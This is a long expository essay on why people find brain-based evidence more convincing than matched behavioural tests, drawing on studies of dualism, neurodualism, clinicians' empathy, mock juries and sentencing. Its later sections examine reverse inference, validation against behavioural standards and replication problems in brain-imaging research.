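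*Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* also raises the possibility that neuroscience is convincing because it seems to supply a cause. Adding neuroscience clearly helped the explanation of babies' arithmetic, in which the parietal lobe "governed the babies' expectations". It helped much less with the attentional blink, a brief lapse in attention, where the neuroscience was in a separate sentence. The researchers suggest that this separation made it easier to see that the neuroscience was irrelevant. However, Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found larger gains even though they always put the neuroscience in a separate sentence at the end. The length experiment also covered only four phenomena, so the difference between babies' arithmetic and the attentional blink could have many other causes.

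Dualism questionnaires don't predict who is swayed by neuroscience, which is a problem for the engine account as well as for Berent's. If neuroscience appeals to people because they see the brain as the engine of the mind, those who believe the mind is separate from the brain should be *less* impressed by it. Fernandez-Duque and his co-authors say that the lack of correlation runs counter to their hypothesis. Berent replies that questionnaires miss tacit beliefs, but defenders of the engine account could say the same.

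The engine account is the most serious rival for matched tests because it could explain the difference between thoughts and sensations without assuming that people feel any discomfort. People say that they hear with their ears and think with their brains. A brain recording may therefore seem like indirect evidence of sensitivity to sound but direct evidence of a belief, whereas a stare is only a distant effect of the belief. A participant who reasoned this way would prefer the brain test more strongly for the belief than for sensitivity to sound, and would feel no relief at discovering that thoughts are physical.

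But if the engine account is right, people should prefer brain evidence most strongly for the traits they most readily locate in the brain. Berent's participants thought that beliefs were less likely than sensations to show up there, and Sandoboe and Berent found a stronger preference for brain evidence when traits seemed less material. Both results count against the engine account. However, Cruz and Mata's participants attributed reading a map to the brain more than they did falling in love, as one would expect if people regard the brain as an organ for thinking. Researchers could settle the matter by asking the same participants where each trait is located and whether they would choose a brain test or a matched behavioural test for it. Berent's account, unlike the engine account, predicts that participants will prefer the brain test most strongly for the traits they are least inclined to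 place in the brain.

### Neurodualism

People can constantly hear that the mind depends on the brain and still think of the two as separate. In *Neurodualism*, Valtonen, Ahn and Cimpian (2021) propose that people reconcile these ideas by assuming that the mind and the brain affect each other, but that the brain has more power over the mind than the reverse.

A series of five studies used both thought experiments and realistic scenarios. In one thought experiment, participants imagined that future scientists could alter exactly 25% of a person's brain and judged how much the mind would change. They also judged how much the brain would change if the scientists altered 25% of the mind. Participants expected altering the brain to have the larger effect. They also thought that a change in the brain comes with a change in the mind more often than the reverse.

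It is hard to say what a correct answer to the 25% question would be, because a quarter of a brain is a definite amount of tissue but it isn't clear what a quarter of a mind is. Someone could also believe that the mind is wholly physical and still give an unequal answer. Damage to a quarter of the brain might be devastating, while changing a quarter of a person's opinions might require only small changes to the connections between neurons. People also favoured the brain in the realistic scenarios, which makes it less likely that the result is due to a strange question. Practising psychotherapists did too, to some extent.

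The judgement about how often changes occur together is easier to assess. If all mental activity is brain activity, every change in the mind involves a change in the brain. But some changes in the brain involve no change in the mind, because the brain also regulates breathing and other processes that a person never notices. Changes in the mind should therefore come with changes in the brain more reliably than the other way round, but the participants judged the opposite.

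This mistake might make a brain test seem unusually trustworthy. Suppose somebody thinks that 90% of changes in the brain come with a change in the mind, but that only 60% of changes in the mind come with a change in the brain. They would treat a spike on a brain scan as almost conclusive evidence of a change in the mind, but would infer little from the absence of a spike. They could therefore doubt that a scan would detect a belief and still be impressed by one that did. Berent explains this combination by relief.

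Neurodualism could also influence people through their ideas about cause and effect. People who think the brain controls the mind and the mind controls behaviour may see a spike as closer to the origin of the problem than a stare. That would be a poor reason to prefer the brain test, because a sign's place in the causal chain doesn't determine how informative it is. Smoking causes airway disease and coughing results from it, but either could have a likelihood ratio of 8.

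But the 25% question is about the mind as a whole, and an asymmetry between mind and brain that was the same for all mental states would increase the preference for the brain test equally for beliefs and sounds. Neurodualism could explain the results of the matched tests only if neurodualists saw a greater asymmetry for thoughts than for sensations. Researchers could check this by asking about specific traits. For example, they could ask people whether a change in the brain would alter a person's beliefs more reliably than a change in beliefs would alter the brain, then test whether the gap is smaller for hearing.

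### What each account predicts

The accounts make different predictions about a choice between matched tests:

| Account | General preference for the brain test? | Stronger for thoughts? | Neuroscience experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief from dualist discomfort | Yes | Yes | Same pattern, unless training overrides intuition |
| Length and jargon | Only if the brain test has a longer or more technical description | No | Little or no preference |
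| Prestige | Yes | No | A preference, if they admire their field |
| Reductive allure | Yes | Only if thoughts seem less bodily | A preference, unless they know that a lower level isn't always better |
| Brain as engine of the mind | Yes | Yes, if people locate thoughts in the brain and sensations in the sense organs | A preference, but no difference between thoughts and sensations |
| Neurodualism | Yes, at least after a positive result | Only if the asymmetry is greater for thoughts | A weaker preference, if training corrects the asymmetry |

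Length, jargon and prestige cannot fully explain the matched-test results, because those results differed between thoughts and sensations. These factors could still contribute to the general preference, and more than one mechanism could be at work. The engine account can explain the difference, but it conflicts with what Berent's participants said about where thoughts show up. Reductive allure and neurodualism can explain the difference only with an extra assumption about thoughts.

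Existing results from experts don't separate the accounts well. The experts in Weisberg and colleagues' experiment may have resisted the neuroscience because they noticed it was irrelevant, but that won't help in a matched test, where the brain information is relevant. Neuroscientists know that sounds and beliefs both involve the brain, so they shouldn't show the difference if it comes from thinking that hearing happens in the ears. Tacit dualism might survive their training, though. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites evidence that even trained neuroscientists sometimes assume the mind doesn't simply reduce to the brain. If neuroscientists also showed a stronger preference for the brain test when the trait was a thought, that would strongly support Berent's account over the engine account.

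Researchers could also add a third matched test, such as a blood test for a hormone that rises with surprise. If people want evidence that a thought is physical, the hormone should provide it, so they should prefer the blood test to the staring test, and more strongly for thoughts than for sensations. If they believe the brain produces the mind, they should prefer the brain test to the blood test. If they are impressed by medical technology, they should prefer both the brain test and the blood test to the staring test, regardless of the trait.

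The irrelevant sentences in Fernandez-Duque and colleagues' study hint at what such an experiment might find. Twelve of the 18 natural science sentences came from genetics, biology or biochemistry, and one of these described how a receptor involved in stress affects people's responses to emotional messages. If any physical cause could make a thought less mysterious, these twelve should have helped almost as much as the sentences about the brain. On average, the natural science sentences helped much less, which favours the engine account. But the other six were about mathematics, physics or computing, and the published averages don't separate them from the biological ones.

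## Does the preference change decisions in clinics and courts?

A preference for brain tests could do harm if it changed how people treat a patient or how long a jury wants to imprison someone, but it would do little if it only affected which test people chose in a short story. In experiments, brain information has often changed what people believe about a patient or an offender, but has changed verdicts and sentences much less often.

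### From "in the brain" to "inborn"

Berent and Platt, who also studied dyslexia, ran two experiments on psychiatric disorders with 80 participants in all. They asked participants to read about patients whom a clinician had diagnosed using either a brain test or a matched behavioural test. In an example that Berent gave Northeastern University (2021), a test for depression shows that a patient responds more strongly to sad faces than to happy ones. Participants are told either that the patient responded this way or that her brain did.

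They then answered questions that neither test addressed, such as whether the patient was born this way and whether her twin sister was likely to have depression. They also answered a question about a hypothetical child born from an egg the patient had donated, who had never seen her. This question is especially useful because the child could have got depression from the patient only through her genes, whereas twins usually share a home as well as genes.

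Dolan (2021) reports in *People tend to incorrectly assume that psychological disorders "in the brain" are immutable and innate* that participants thought a disorder was more likely to run in the family, and would last longer, when a brain test was used to diagnose it. They were also less willing to be close to the patient, for example as a roommate. Doubts about the behavioural test could explain some of this, since participants who suspected that the patient wasn't really depressed would see less risk of depression in her twin. Such doubts don't explain as well why participants expected the same disorder to last longer after a brain test.

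Berent and Platt's explanation combines intuitive dualism with essentialism. Because people are dualists, they don't take it for granted that a psychiatric disorder is in the body, so the brain test seems to give them information that the behavioural test doesn't. Because they are also essentialists, they see a disorder that turns up in the body as part of the patient's essence and conclude that she was born with it and will keep it. The disorder also makes her seem fundamentally different from other people, which may be why participants didn't want her as a roommate.

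The inference goes wrong at the dualist step. Suppose a participant thinks there is a 50% chance that a disorder is inborn. She believes that inborn disorders are always in the brain, but that only half of acquired ones are. Learning that the disorder is in the brain then has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises her probability that it is inborn to 67%. She has calculated correctly from a false belief about acquired disorders. Every psychological state is a brain state, as Berent told Dolan, and Berent and Sansiveri point out that learning changes the brain. Someone who becomes afraid of dogs after a bite has a different brain afterwards. If acquired disorders are also always in the brain, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability should stay at 50%.

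Inborn disorders are not always permanent. Dyslexia, for example, is heritable, but the right interventions can remedy its symptoms. Psychiatric diagnoses also change a lot over a lifetime. Dolan cites long-term research in which almost nobody received one pure diagnosis and kept it.

The dyslexia experiments support the same account. In one, participants compared two men who read slowly. Jack confuses letters such as *b* and *p*, while John has trouble sounding out unfamiliar words, so "kat" seems no more like an animal's name to him than "vat" does. Participants considered Jack's difficulty more severe, permanent, biological and heritable, although John's is the more typical symptom among English readers. Berent and Platt think this is because people associate vision with the eyes, and so with the body. But the two men have different symptoms, and participants may have heard more about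 reversed letters. The experiment with the identical twins avoids this problem because both twins have the same symptoms, and participants still thought dyslexia was more heritable when it showed up in a brain scan.

Telling people that an emotion is acquired may not stop them from inferring that it is innate because it is located in the brain. In *Essentialist Biases in Reasoning About Emotions*, Berent, Barrett and Platt (2020) asked participants whether hunter-gatherers who had never met Westerners would recognise various emotions. Participants who read that the emotions were in specific brain areas concluded that the emotions were innate, even when the experimenters told them that people acquire them.

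All of these experiments come from one laboratory. The psychiatric ones were small and recruited native English speakers through Mechanical Turk. They also measured what people said about imaginary patients, and people might not turn down a real roommate because of a brain scan.

### How clinicians respond

A clinician's pessimism could affect a patient's treatment as well as hurt their feelings. Lebowitz and Ahn (2014), in *Effects of biological explanations for mental disorders on clinicians' empathy*, tested practising mental health clinicians in the United States. In the first two studies, 132 and 105 clinicians read about patients with schizophrenia, social phobia, depression or obsessive–compulsive disorder. Some passages explained the disorder by the patient's genes and brain, and others by events in the patient's life. Each clinician read both kinds and rated how well words such as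 "warm" and "compassionate" described their feelings towards each patient.

Clinicians felt less empathy for patients when the explanation was biological. If the differences between their ratings follow a bell curve, the published statistics imply that this was true of about 70% of the clinicians in the first study and 66% in the second. In both studies, the effect appeared among psychiatrists as well as clinicians without a medical degree. In a third study, 106 clinicians read explanations that mixed both kinds of information but emphasised one of them. A mainly biological explanation still reduced empathy, in about 62% of the clinicians by the same calculation.

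Biological explanations also made clinicians less confident that psychotherapy would help. They increased confidence in medication, except for schizophrenia in the first study. These ratings bear more directly on treatment decisions than feelings of warmth do, since a clinician who doubts that psychotherapy will work is presumably less likely to recommend it.

However, Lebowitz and Ahn did not make the two explanations equally informative. Clinicians can find possible topics for therapy in a life history but not in a passage about genes, so it could be reasonable for them to expect less from psychotherapy after reading about genes. The studies also had no group of patients without an explanation, so biological explanations may have reduced empathy, or life histories may have increased it.

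The clinicians rated the biological explanation as less useful than the life history for every disorder except schizophrenia, so the drop in empathy can't be due to a general belief that biological information is better. Lebowitz and Ahn suggest that biological explanations make a patient seem more like a mechanism and less like a person.

Brain information doesn't always change how people see a disorder. Racine, Sattler and Escande (2017), in *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction*, surveyed 2,378 Germans about people addicted to alcohol or cocaine. Some participants first read about the effects of addiction on the brain, saw a brain image, or did both. The text and image together made people with a cocaine addiction seem less able to choose freely, but the effect was modest. Participants' own characteristics, such as education, mattered more than the brain information.

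### Sentencing a psychopath

If jurors overrate brain evidence, courts may have grounds to exclude it. Under US federal rules, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if the danger that it will prejudice or mislead the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. Saks, Schweitzer and colleagues (2014) say in *The Impact of Neuroimages in the Sentencing Phase of Capital Trials* that a brain image would be a serious candidate for exclusion if it impressed jurors but gave them very little information.

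Among courtroom experiments, *The role of neurological and psychological explanations in legal judgments* (Marshall, Lilienfeld and colleagues, 2017) comes closest to comparing matched tests. Its mock jurors read about a man who strangled another driver after a minor car accident. An expert then testified that the man was a psychopath. For some jurors the expert was a neuroscientist who had found too little activity in two brain areas, the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex. For others it was a psychiatrist who relied on psychological methods. Both experts put the man at the 95th percentile on a scale of psychopathy and gave the scale's error rate as 30–35%.

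Marshall and colleagues expected jurors to be more lenient after hearing about the man's brain. But among 758 mock jurors, the type of testimony did not significantly affect the length of the sentence or the choice of where he should serve it, which ranged from a treatment facility to a "supermax" prison. Adding a brain image made no significant difference either. With that many participants, the study had a better than 90% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.25, the average for irrelevant neuroscience in Bennett and McLaughlin's meta-analysis.

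One possible reason for the result is that evidence with an error rate of 30–35% is weak. If the scale missed a third of psychopaths and wrongly flagged a third of other people, a positive result would have a likelihood ratio of only 2, and jurors may have thought that neither expert's evidence was very informative. But Marshall and colleagues ran a second study, with 400 people, in which neither expert mentioned an error rate or a percentile, to see whether jurors would then assume that the neuroscientist's method was better. If they did, the assumption had no significant effect on their sentences.

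In both studies, the brain testimony did lead jurors to consider the man more treatable and less dangerous, with effect sizes between about 0.15 and 0.25. This is hard to reconcile with Berent and Platt's finding that people expect a disorder to last longer when a brain test reveals it. The result also surprised Marshall and colleagues, who suggest that psychopathy is a special case. Many people already think psychopaths are born bad, so a brain abnormality does little to make the condition seem more inborn, but it can make the man seem unlucky and give doctors something to treat.

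The two results may also conflict less than they seem. The treatability score partly reflected whether jurors thought the man should have medicine, and the clinicians in Lebowitz and Ahn's study were likewise more confident in medication when an explanation was biological. A juror can believe both that a condition will last for life if untreated and that a drug would help.

Marshall and colleagues matched the two experts' methods for accuracy but not the content of their testimony. The psychiatrist testified that the man lacked feelings of guilt, which some jurors might take as a reason to punish him more. The neuroscientist described underactive brain areas. The study found no difference in sentencing, but a difference would have been hard to interpret because the testimony varied in this way.

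### Verdicts and death sentences

Brain evidence did affect verdicts in *The influence of FMRI lie detection evidence on juror decision-making* (McCabe, Castel and Rhodes, 2010). The researchers gave 330 potential jurors a summary of a criminal trial. In some versions, a lie detection test (a polygraph, a thermal image of the face or an fMRI scan) indicated that the defendant was lying about having committed the crime. The fMRI evidence led to more guilty verdicts than either of the other tests or no lie detection evidence. But when the validity of the fMRI test was questioned in cross-examination, guilty verdicts fell to the level seen without lie detection evidence.

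This finding is the clearest sign that jurors may convict more readily because of a brain scan. But a juror could reasonably think that fMRI detects lies better than a polygraph does, so the finding doesn't show that the jurors were wrong to be swayed. The British Psychological Society notes that they were students who read a summary instead of attending a trial.

*Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* (Aono, Yaffe and Kober, 2019), a review of mock-jury research, describes an experiment by Greene and Cahill on the death penalty. All the jurors heard that a man who had murdered his cellmate suffered from psychosis. Some also heard that neuropsychological tests had shown poor impulse control, which suggested damage to the front of his brain. Others heard this and saw brain images. When the prosecution's expert said the man was likely to be dangerous in future, jurors who heard the test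 results were 12 times less likely to sentence him to death than those who heard only the diagnosis. The images had no further effect.

Neuropsychological tests are behavioural tests, because they measure how well a person performs tasks. The man's poor impulse control, the suggestion of brain damage, or both could have swayed the jurors. Discover's *Do Brain Scans Sway Juries?* points out that the jurors were also all psychology undergraduates, who might be unusually resistant to brain scans or unusually impressed by test scores.

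Saks and colleagues studied death sentences in two larger experiments, with 825 and 882 people eligible to serve on a jury in a capital case. The defendant was a psychopath, had schizophrenia or had no disorder. The expert evidence was clinical, genetic or neurological, and the neurological evidence came with or without images.

The effect of the brain evidence depended on the diagnosis. Jurors who saw brain images held a psychopath less responsible and were less likely to sentence him to death. If the defendant had schizophrenia, images made him seem more responsible, while neurological evidence without images reduced death sentences. A simple tendency to trust brain evidence would not produce this pattern. The result for psychopaths may rest mainly on the second experiment, because Aono and colleagues list images as having no effect on death sentences in the first.

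Jurors tended to move in the direction the lawyer wanted when an expert gave neurological evidence with images, but in the opposite direction when the expert gave clinical or genetic evidence, or neurological evidence without images. With so many combinations of diagnosis, evidence and lawyer, some differences will appear by chance, so this result needs replication.

*Neuroimages as evidence in a mens rea defense* (2011) combines four experiments in which 1,476 mock jurors judged whether a defendant was capable of the criminal intent the charge required. Neuroscience evidence was better than clinical psychology evidence at persuading jurors that a disorder had reduced the defendant's control over his actions, but it did not lead to different verdicts.

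These experiments differ in how fairly they compared brain evidence with the alternative:

| Experiment | What other jurors heard | Was the information matched? | Effect of brain evidence on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall and colleagues, first study | A psychiatrist who gave the same error rate | Yes for accuracy, but not for content | None found |
| Marshall and colleagues, second study | A psychiatrist who gave no error rate | No, jurors had to guess the accuracy | None found |
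| McCabe and colleagues | Polygraph or thermal imaging evidence | Uncertain, since the methods may differ in accuracy | More guilty verdicts |
| Greene and Cahill | The diagnosis alone | No, the brain evidence came with test results | Fewer death sentences if the man seemed dangerous |
| Saks and colleagues, first experiment | No expert evidence | No | Fewer death sentences for schizophrenia, without images |
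| *Neuroimages as evidence in a mens rea defense* | Clinical psychological evidence | Not for accuracy | None found |

In the two death penalty experiments, jurors who heard the brain evidence also knew more about the defendant than the other jurors did, so they had some reason to choose a different sentence. Only one study gave both kinds of evidence the same error rate, and it found no difference in sentences. However, its defendant was a psychopath who had strangled a stranger, and jurors might be more willing to adjust the sentence of someone with depression.

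### Why beliefs change more than sentences

Brain evidence can affect jurors' ratings of a defendant much more than the sentences they give. In Marshall and colleagues' first study, the brain testimony raised ratings of the man's treatability by about 0.15 standard deviations. Treatability ratings had a correlation of −0.42 with sentence length. Even if this correlation arose entirely because jurors gave shorter sentences when they thought the man was treatable, the testimony would have shortened sentences by only 0.15 × 0.42, or about 0.06 standard deviations. Researchers would need about 4,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. Marshall and colleagues had fewer than 400. Their result is good evidence against a large effect on sentences, but not against a tiny one.

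A verdict is also less sensitive than a rating, because a juror can usually choose only between a few options. If brain evidence makes a juror slightly less sure that a defendant could control himself, she will still convict him unless she was already close to acquitting. The verdict may also depend on intent rather than self-control. In the mens rea experiments, jurors had to decide whether the defendant intended to do harm, and a man with poor self-control can still intend to hurt somebody. In a murder case, the seriousness of the crime may matter more to jurors than anything an expert says about its cause.

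Brain evidence may sometimes have strong effects on individual jurors that cancel out in the average. *The effect of neuroscientific evidence on sentencing* reports that the effect depends on what people think prison is for. If the evidence suggests that a man couldn't control his actions, a juror who thinks prison is for deserved punishment might shorten his sentence, while one who wants to protect the public might lengthen it.

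*The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, by Nicholas Scurich and Adam Shniderman, shows how existing opinions can produce this kind of cancellation. In the first of two experiments, 150 people read a newspaper article about a made-up study of violent offenders. The offenders had watched a video of either an execution or an inmate in solitary confinement, and then had an fMRI scan. In one version of the article, the execution changed activity in the prefrontal cortex, and the lead researcher concluded that the death penalty deters crime. In the other, it didn't, and he drew the opposite conclusion.

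Supporters of the death penalty thought the neuroscience was better when it showed that executions deter crime, and opponents thought it was better when it didn't. In the second experiment, 149 people read an article about whether a fetus can feel pain, and the pattern was even stronger among supporters and opponents of abortion. Neither conclusion was significantly more convincing on average in either experiment. If a jury contains people with opposing views about punishment, the same scan could strengthen each side's opinion and leave the average sentence unchanged.

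These experiments included no behavioural evidence for comparison, but they suggest that a brain scan is unlikely to settle an argument between jurors who already disagree about the death penalty.

### Brain evidence in real trials

Real cases are harder to interpret because nobody assigns defendants at random to a brain scan or a psychological test. The number of US judicial opinions discussing neuroscientific evidence rose from about 100 in 2005 to as many as 300 in 2012, according to *The effect of neuroscientific evidence on sentencing*. The paper also cites an estimate that only 20% of defendants who use such evidence get a favourable outcome, but this doesn't measure how many of them would have done as well without it.

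Appeals provide some evidence that courts take brain evidence seriously. In the US, a convicted defendant can appeal by arguing that his lawyer did such a poor job that it may have changed the result. Aono and colleagues describe a review by Denno of 553 criminal cases that involved neuroscientific evidence. About 28% of these appeals succeeded in the cases she reviewed, compared with 4% of all such appeals in California over a ten-year period. In all but one of the successful appeals, the ruling was based partly on the lawyer's failure to make proper use of neuroscientific evidence. But defendants with signs of brain damage may have had stronger cases anyway, and the missing evidence might have been relevant, so the success rate doesn't show that judges would value a scan above an equally informative behavioural test.

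Octavio Choi, a forensic psychiatrist, says in *What Neuroscience Can and Cannot Answer* (2017) that people in the cases he has worked on gave too much weight to isolated brain findings and too little to clinical observation and other behavioural evidence. His experience includes the lawyers and experts who decide what a jury will hear, and mock-jury experiments leave these people out. But an expert witness sees an unusual selection of cases and may remember the worst ones most clearly.

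Brain evidence can affect the outcome of a case that never reaches a jury. Herbert Weinstein, an advertising executive in New York, killed his wife and threw her body from their 12th-floor apartment. Scans revealed a large cyst on the left side of his brain, and his lawyers planned to use them to argue that he was insane. Most such cysts cause no symptoms, and Choi points out that the scans could not show whether this one had impaired Weinstein's judgement. The judge still ruled that a jury could see them. The prosecutor then let Weinstein plead guilty to manslaughter instead of murder, and Weinstein's lawyer suggested that the prosecutor would never have agreed to this if the judge had excluded the scans. If the lawyer was right, the prosecutor's fear that the scans would persuade jurors was enough to change the outcome.

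## Is it a mistake to prefer the brain evidence?

If someone accepts that a brain test and a behavioural test have the same error rates, she has no evidential reason to prefer either. She can still choose the brain test arbitrarily, and this is harmless unless it makes her more confident in the diagnosis or willing to miss more cases for the sake of using a brain test.

Outside the laboratory, nobody guarantees that two tests are equally accurate. A patient choosing between a brain recording and an eye tracker must guess how accurate each one is, and participants may rely on the same guess in an experiment. If brain tests usually were more accurate, participants could reasonably doubt an experimenter who said in one sentence that this one was not.

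### When a brain test could be better

A brain test might be harder to fake. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* points out that people are skilled at hiding their mental states, and a defendant who would get a shorter sentence for having a disorder has a reason to fail a behavioural test on purpose. Suppose that 5% of people without a condition do this, in addition to the 10% whom the imaginary clinic's behavioural test already wrongly flags. The likelihood ratio of a positive result falls from 8 to about 5.3, so a positive result raises a patient's chance of having the condition from 10% to 37%, instead of to 47%. A brain test that nobody could fake would keep its ratio of 8.

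But a defendant can also move his head in a scanner or think about something else, so researchers would have to check how easily people can cheat on each brain test. And in the autism example, few patients would know that a long stare at Jane counts as a sign of autism.

Brain activity may also distinguish between mental processes that behaviour doesn't. Psychologists have long argued about whether recognising a word from a list involves one kind of memory or two. People sometimes say they remember seeing the word and sometimes say they just know it was there, but a single kind of memory that varies in strength might produce both answers. Henson (2006) describes different patterns of brain activity for the two answers, which seem to favour two kinds of memory, assuming that blood flow tracks neural activity in the same way in both regions involved. If a brain test detects something that behaviour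 doesn't show, people are right to prefer it, but then the two tests aren't equally informative.

### Adding a second test

A brain test can be worth running even if it is no better than the behavioural test. If the imaginary clinic's two tests, which each detect 80% of cases and wrongly flag 10% of other patients, make their errors independently, 1,000 patients who take both would get these results:

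| Results | Have the condition | Do not have it | Chance of having it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 64 | 9 | 88% |
| One positive, one negative | 32 | 162 | 16% |
| Both negative | 4 | 729 | 0.5% |

After one positive result, a patient's probability is 47%, or odds of 0.89. A second positive result multiplies the odds by 8 again, to 7.1, which is a probability of 88%. The probability rises because the second test flags most of the patients whom the first test correctly identified, but only nine of the first test's 90 false alarms.

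A brain test that made the same errors as the behavioural test would add nothing. Real tests probably share some of their errors but not all. A patient without autism who didn't notice that Jane was looking away when Bob moved her keys will be surprised at where she looks for them, so he will both stare and show a spike. A patient without autism who stares because he likes Jane's coat will test positive only on the gaze test. Suppose the brain test repeats half of the gaze test's 90 false alarms. Then 64 patients with autism and 45 without it test positive on both, so a patient who does has a 59% chance of having autism.

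If a clinician starts with the brain test instead, the gaze test adds just as much. A different behavioural test, such as an interview with the patient's parents, could add more than either, because its result doesn't depend on whether the patient followed the video.

Clinicians have usually talked to a patient before they order any test. A participant who assumes this might reasonably choose the brain test to get a different kind of evidence, even if they think that, taken alone, it is no better than the behavioural test.

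*The Limited Relevance of Neuroimaging in Insanity Evaluations* (Vitacco, Gottfried and colleagues, 2019) found no replicated evidence that brain imaging improves on simpler and cheaper ways of making a diagnosis. Those simpler ways leave plenty of room for improvement. In one study the paper cites, 165 defendants each had up to three independent evaluations, and the evaluators all agreed on whether the defendant was insane in only 55% of cases. But experts can also disagree about scans. At John Hinckley's trial for trying to assassinate President Reagan, defence experts called his brain scan abnormal, while prosecution experts called it "no more a sign of a mental illness than premature balding would be".

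### From brain activity to a mental state

Pictures of fearful faces reliably activate the amygdala, but so do learning, surprise and attention, according to *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*. An active amygdala therefore doesn't show that somebody is afraid. Inferring a mental process from activity in a brain region is called reverse inference, and it is weak when many processes activate the same region. In one experiment, researchers found more activity in rats' striatum when the rats suckled their pups than when they received cocaine, and concluded that suckling was more rewarding. That conclusion holds only if little besides reward activates the striatum.

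*Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (Poldrack, 2006) estimated the strength of a more familiar reverse inference, from activity in Broca's area to the use of language. Poldrack searched a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers. The area was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language (19%) and in 199 of the 2,353 that didn't (8.5%). Activity there was therefore about 2.3 times as likely when language was involved (the likelihood ratio). Observing it would raise the probability that a task involves language from 50% to 69%, or from 10% to only 20%.

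Smaller regions were more informative, with a ratio of 4.5 for a cube 4 mm wide and 1.7 for one 40 mm wide. But the region researchers often call Broca's area has about the volume of a 28 mm cube. The database also sorted experiments into broad categories such as language and memory, so it couldn't be used to measure how well brain activity identifies anything as specific as a belief about somebody's keys.

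*When fixing problems kills personal development* rightly calls it too pessimistic to conclude from Poldrack's critique, as some researchers did, that all reverse inferences are invalid. A ratio of 2.3 still provides some evidence, though it is weak.

Behaviour has the same problem, as Poldrack points out, since people also stare for many reasons. Reverse inference is therefore not a reason to trust the gaze test more than the brain test. It also doesn't count against a brain test with known error rates, because the false-alarm rate already includes patients who show the spike only because they are startled. The danger of reverse inference is greatest when somebody sees activity on a scan and doesn't know how common it is in people without the condition.

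Behavioural evidence can strengthen a reverse inference. Greene and colleagues scanned people considering moral dilemmas, and inferred from the active regions that some dilemmas engaged the emotions more than others. In the more personal dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save several others, participants took longer to approve of the action than to reject it. The researchers interpreted the delay as a sign of emotional conflict. If they were right, Poldrack says, the scans and the response times together are stronger evidence than the scans alone.

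### Checking brain tests against behaviour

Researchers usually judge how well a brain test detects depression by comparing it with a diagnosis based on what patients say and do. *Neuroimaging and neurophysiologic biomarkers for diagnosis and prognosis of depressive disorders* (Sowerby, Landsteiner and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US Department of Veterans Affairs, covers 441 studies of brain tests for depression and other disorders. It includes diagnostic studies only if they compared the brain test with a standard such as a structured interview, a clinician's rating of symptoms or the patient's own report.

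Such a comparison can't show that a brain test is better than the standard. Suppose the imaginary clinic uses its behavioural test to evaluate a perfect new brain test. The behavioural test flags 170 patients, 80 of whom have the condition, and misses another 20 who do. The brain test flags exactly the 100 patients who have the condition. If the clinic treats the behavioural results as correct, the brain test seems to miss 90 of 170 cases and raise 20 false alarms.

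The clinic could discover its mistake by following the patients for several years. But it would mostly be tracking their behaviour, such as whether they can work or whether their symptoms return.

The gaze test for young children has the same limitation, because its accuracy was measured against experts' diagnoses, so the limitation doesn't favour gaze over brain activity. But if the main evidence that a brain test works is its agreement with interviews, that is a reason not to treat the test as the final authority when it contradicts a careful interview.

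Many of these studies also evaluate brain tests on an easy task. Sowerby and colleagues found 201 studies of diagnosing depression, of which 193 included healthy people for comparison but only 32 included people with bipolar disorder. A clinician rarely needs a scan to tell a depressed patient from a healthy volunteer. Telling depression from bipolar disorder is harder, and a brain test could do well in most of these studies without helping clinicians do it.

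### Small samples

Diagnosis relies on differences between people, and many reported links between such differences and the brain have failed to replicate. In *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (2022), Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues used data from about 50,000 people to find out why. They correlated brain features, such as cortical thickness, with measures of cognitive ability and mental health. The largest correlation they could replicate between a single brain feature and a single trait was 0.16, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the trait.

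A typical brain-imaging study has about 25 participants. In a sample that small, chance alone can make a correlation look about 0.5 higher or lower than it is. A true correlation of 0.1 will usually reach statistical significance only if chance has exaggerated it, so published correlations tend to be exaggerated, and later studies tend to find much smaller ones. When Marek and colleagues simulated studies of different sizes, only about 5% of associations replicated with fewer than 500 people, compared with about 25% with almost 2,000.

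Even these figures may be too optimistic. Marek and colleagues simulated small studies by drawing repeatedly from one large dataset, so any accidental correlation in the dataset tended to reappear in the samples. When Burns, Fracasso and Rousselet tested the method on random numbers in *Bias in data-driven replicability analysis of univariate brain-wide association studies* (2025), it estimated a 63% chance of detecting effects that didn't exist, when the correct figure was 5%. They conclude that studies testing thousands of separate correlations need tens of thousands of participants.

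Researchers can do better by combining signals from across the brain. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) defend this approach in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, and Marek and colleagues used it to get a correlation of 0.39 with one measure of intelligence, compared with 0.16 for the best single feature. Marek and colleagues also exempt several other kinds of brain research from their criticism, such as studies of brain damage and studies that scan the same people before and after a treatment. Small samples are often enough to show which areas respond to a task on average. But when Marek and colleagues used activity during tasks to predict how people differ, the correlations were about as small as before.

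Their data also contradict the idea that brain measures are naturally more reliable. A reliability of 1 means that two measurements of the same person agree perfectly. The reliability was 0.90 for a set of cognitive tests and 0.94 for a mental health checklist, but between 0.39 and 0.79 for a common measure of brain activity at rest. Cortical thickness was more reliable than any of these, at over 0.96. The students in Munro and Munro's experiment who saw no reliability problem with an anatomical MRI scan therefore had a point, although a consistent measurement can still be weak evidence of whether a politician has Alzheimer's.

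Researchers have known for years that small samples are a problem, but most have not solved it. In *Brain Association Studies in 2024*, Wacker, Paul and Scharfenecker (2026) reviewed 515 studies that linked psychological differences to the brain. The median study had 101 participants, and researchers had publicly registered their plans in advance for only 5% of the studies. Yet 96% reported at least one significant association. Studies this small should often miss a real but modest link, so Wacker and colleagues suspect that many of the published associations are false positives.

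### Psychiatric imaging in 2025 and 2026

In 1976, Eve Johnstone and colleagues scanned 18 people with schizophrenia and eight healthy people, and found that the brain's fluid-filled spaces were larger in those with schizophrenia. Almost 50 years and thousands of studies later, psychiatrists still have no reliable imaging test for diagnosing an individual patient or choosing a treatment, according to *Why doesn't neuroimaging work in Psychiatry?* (McCutcheon, Jauhar and Pillinger, 2025). Patients differ from healthy people on average, but individual scans overlap too much to provide such a test.

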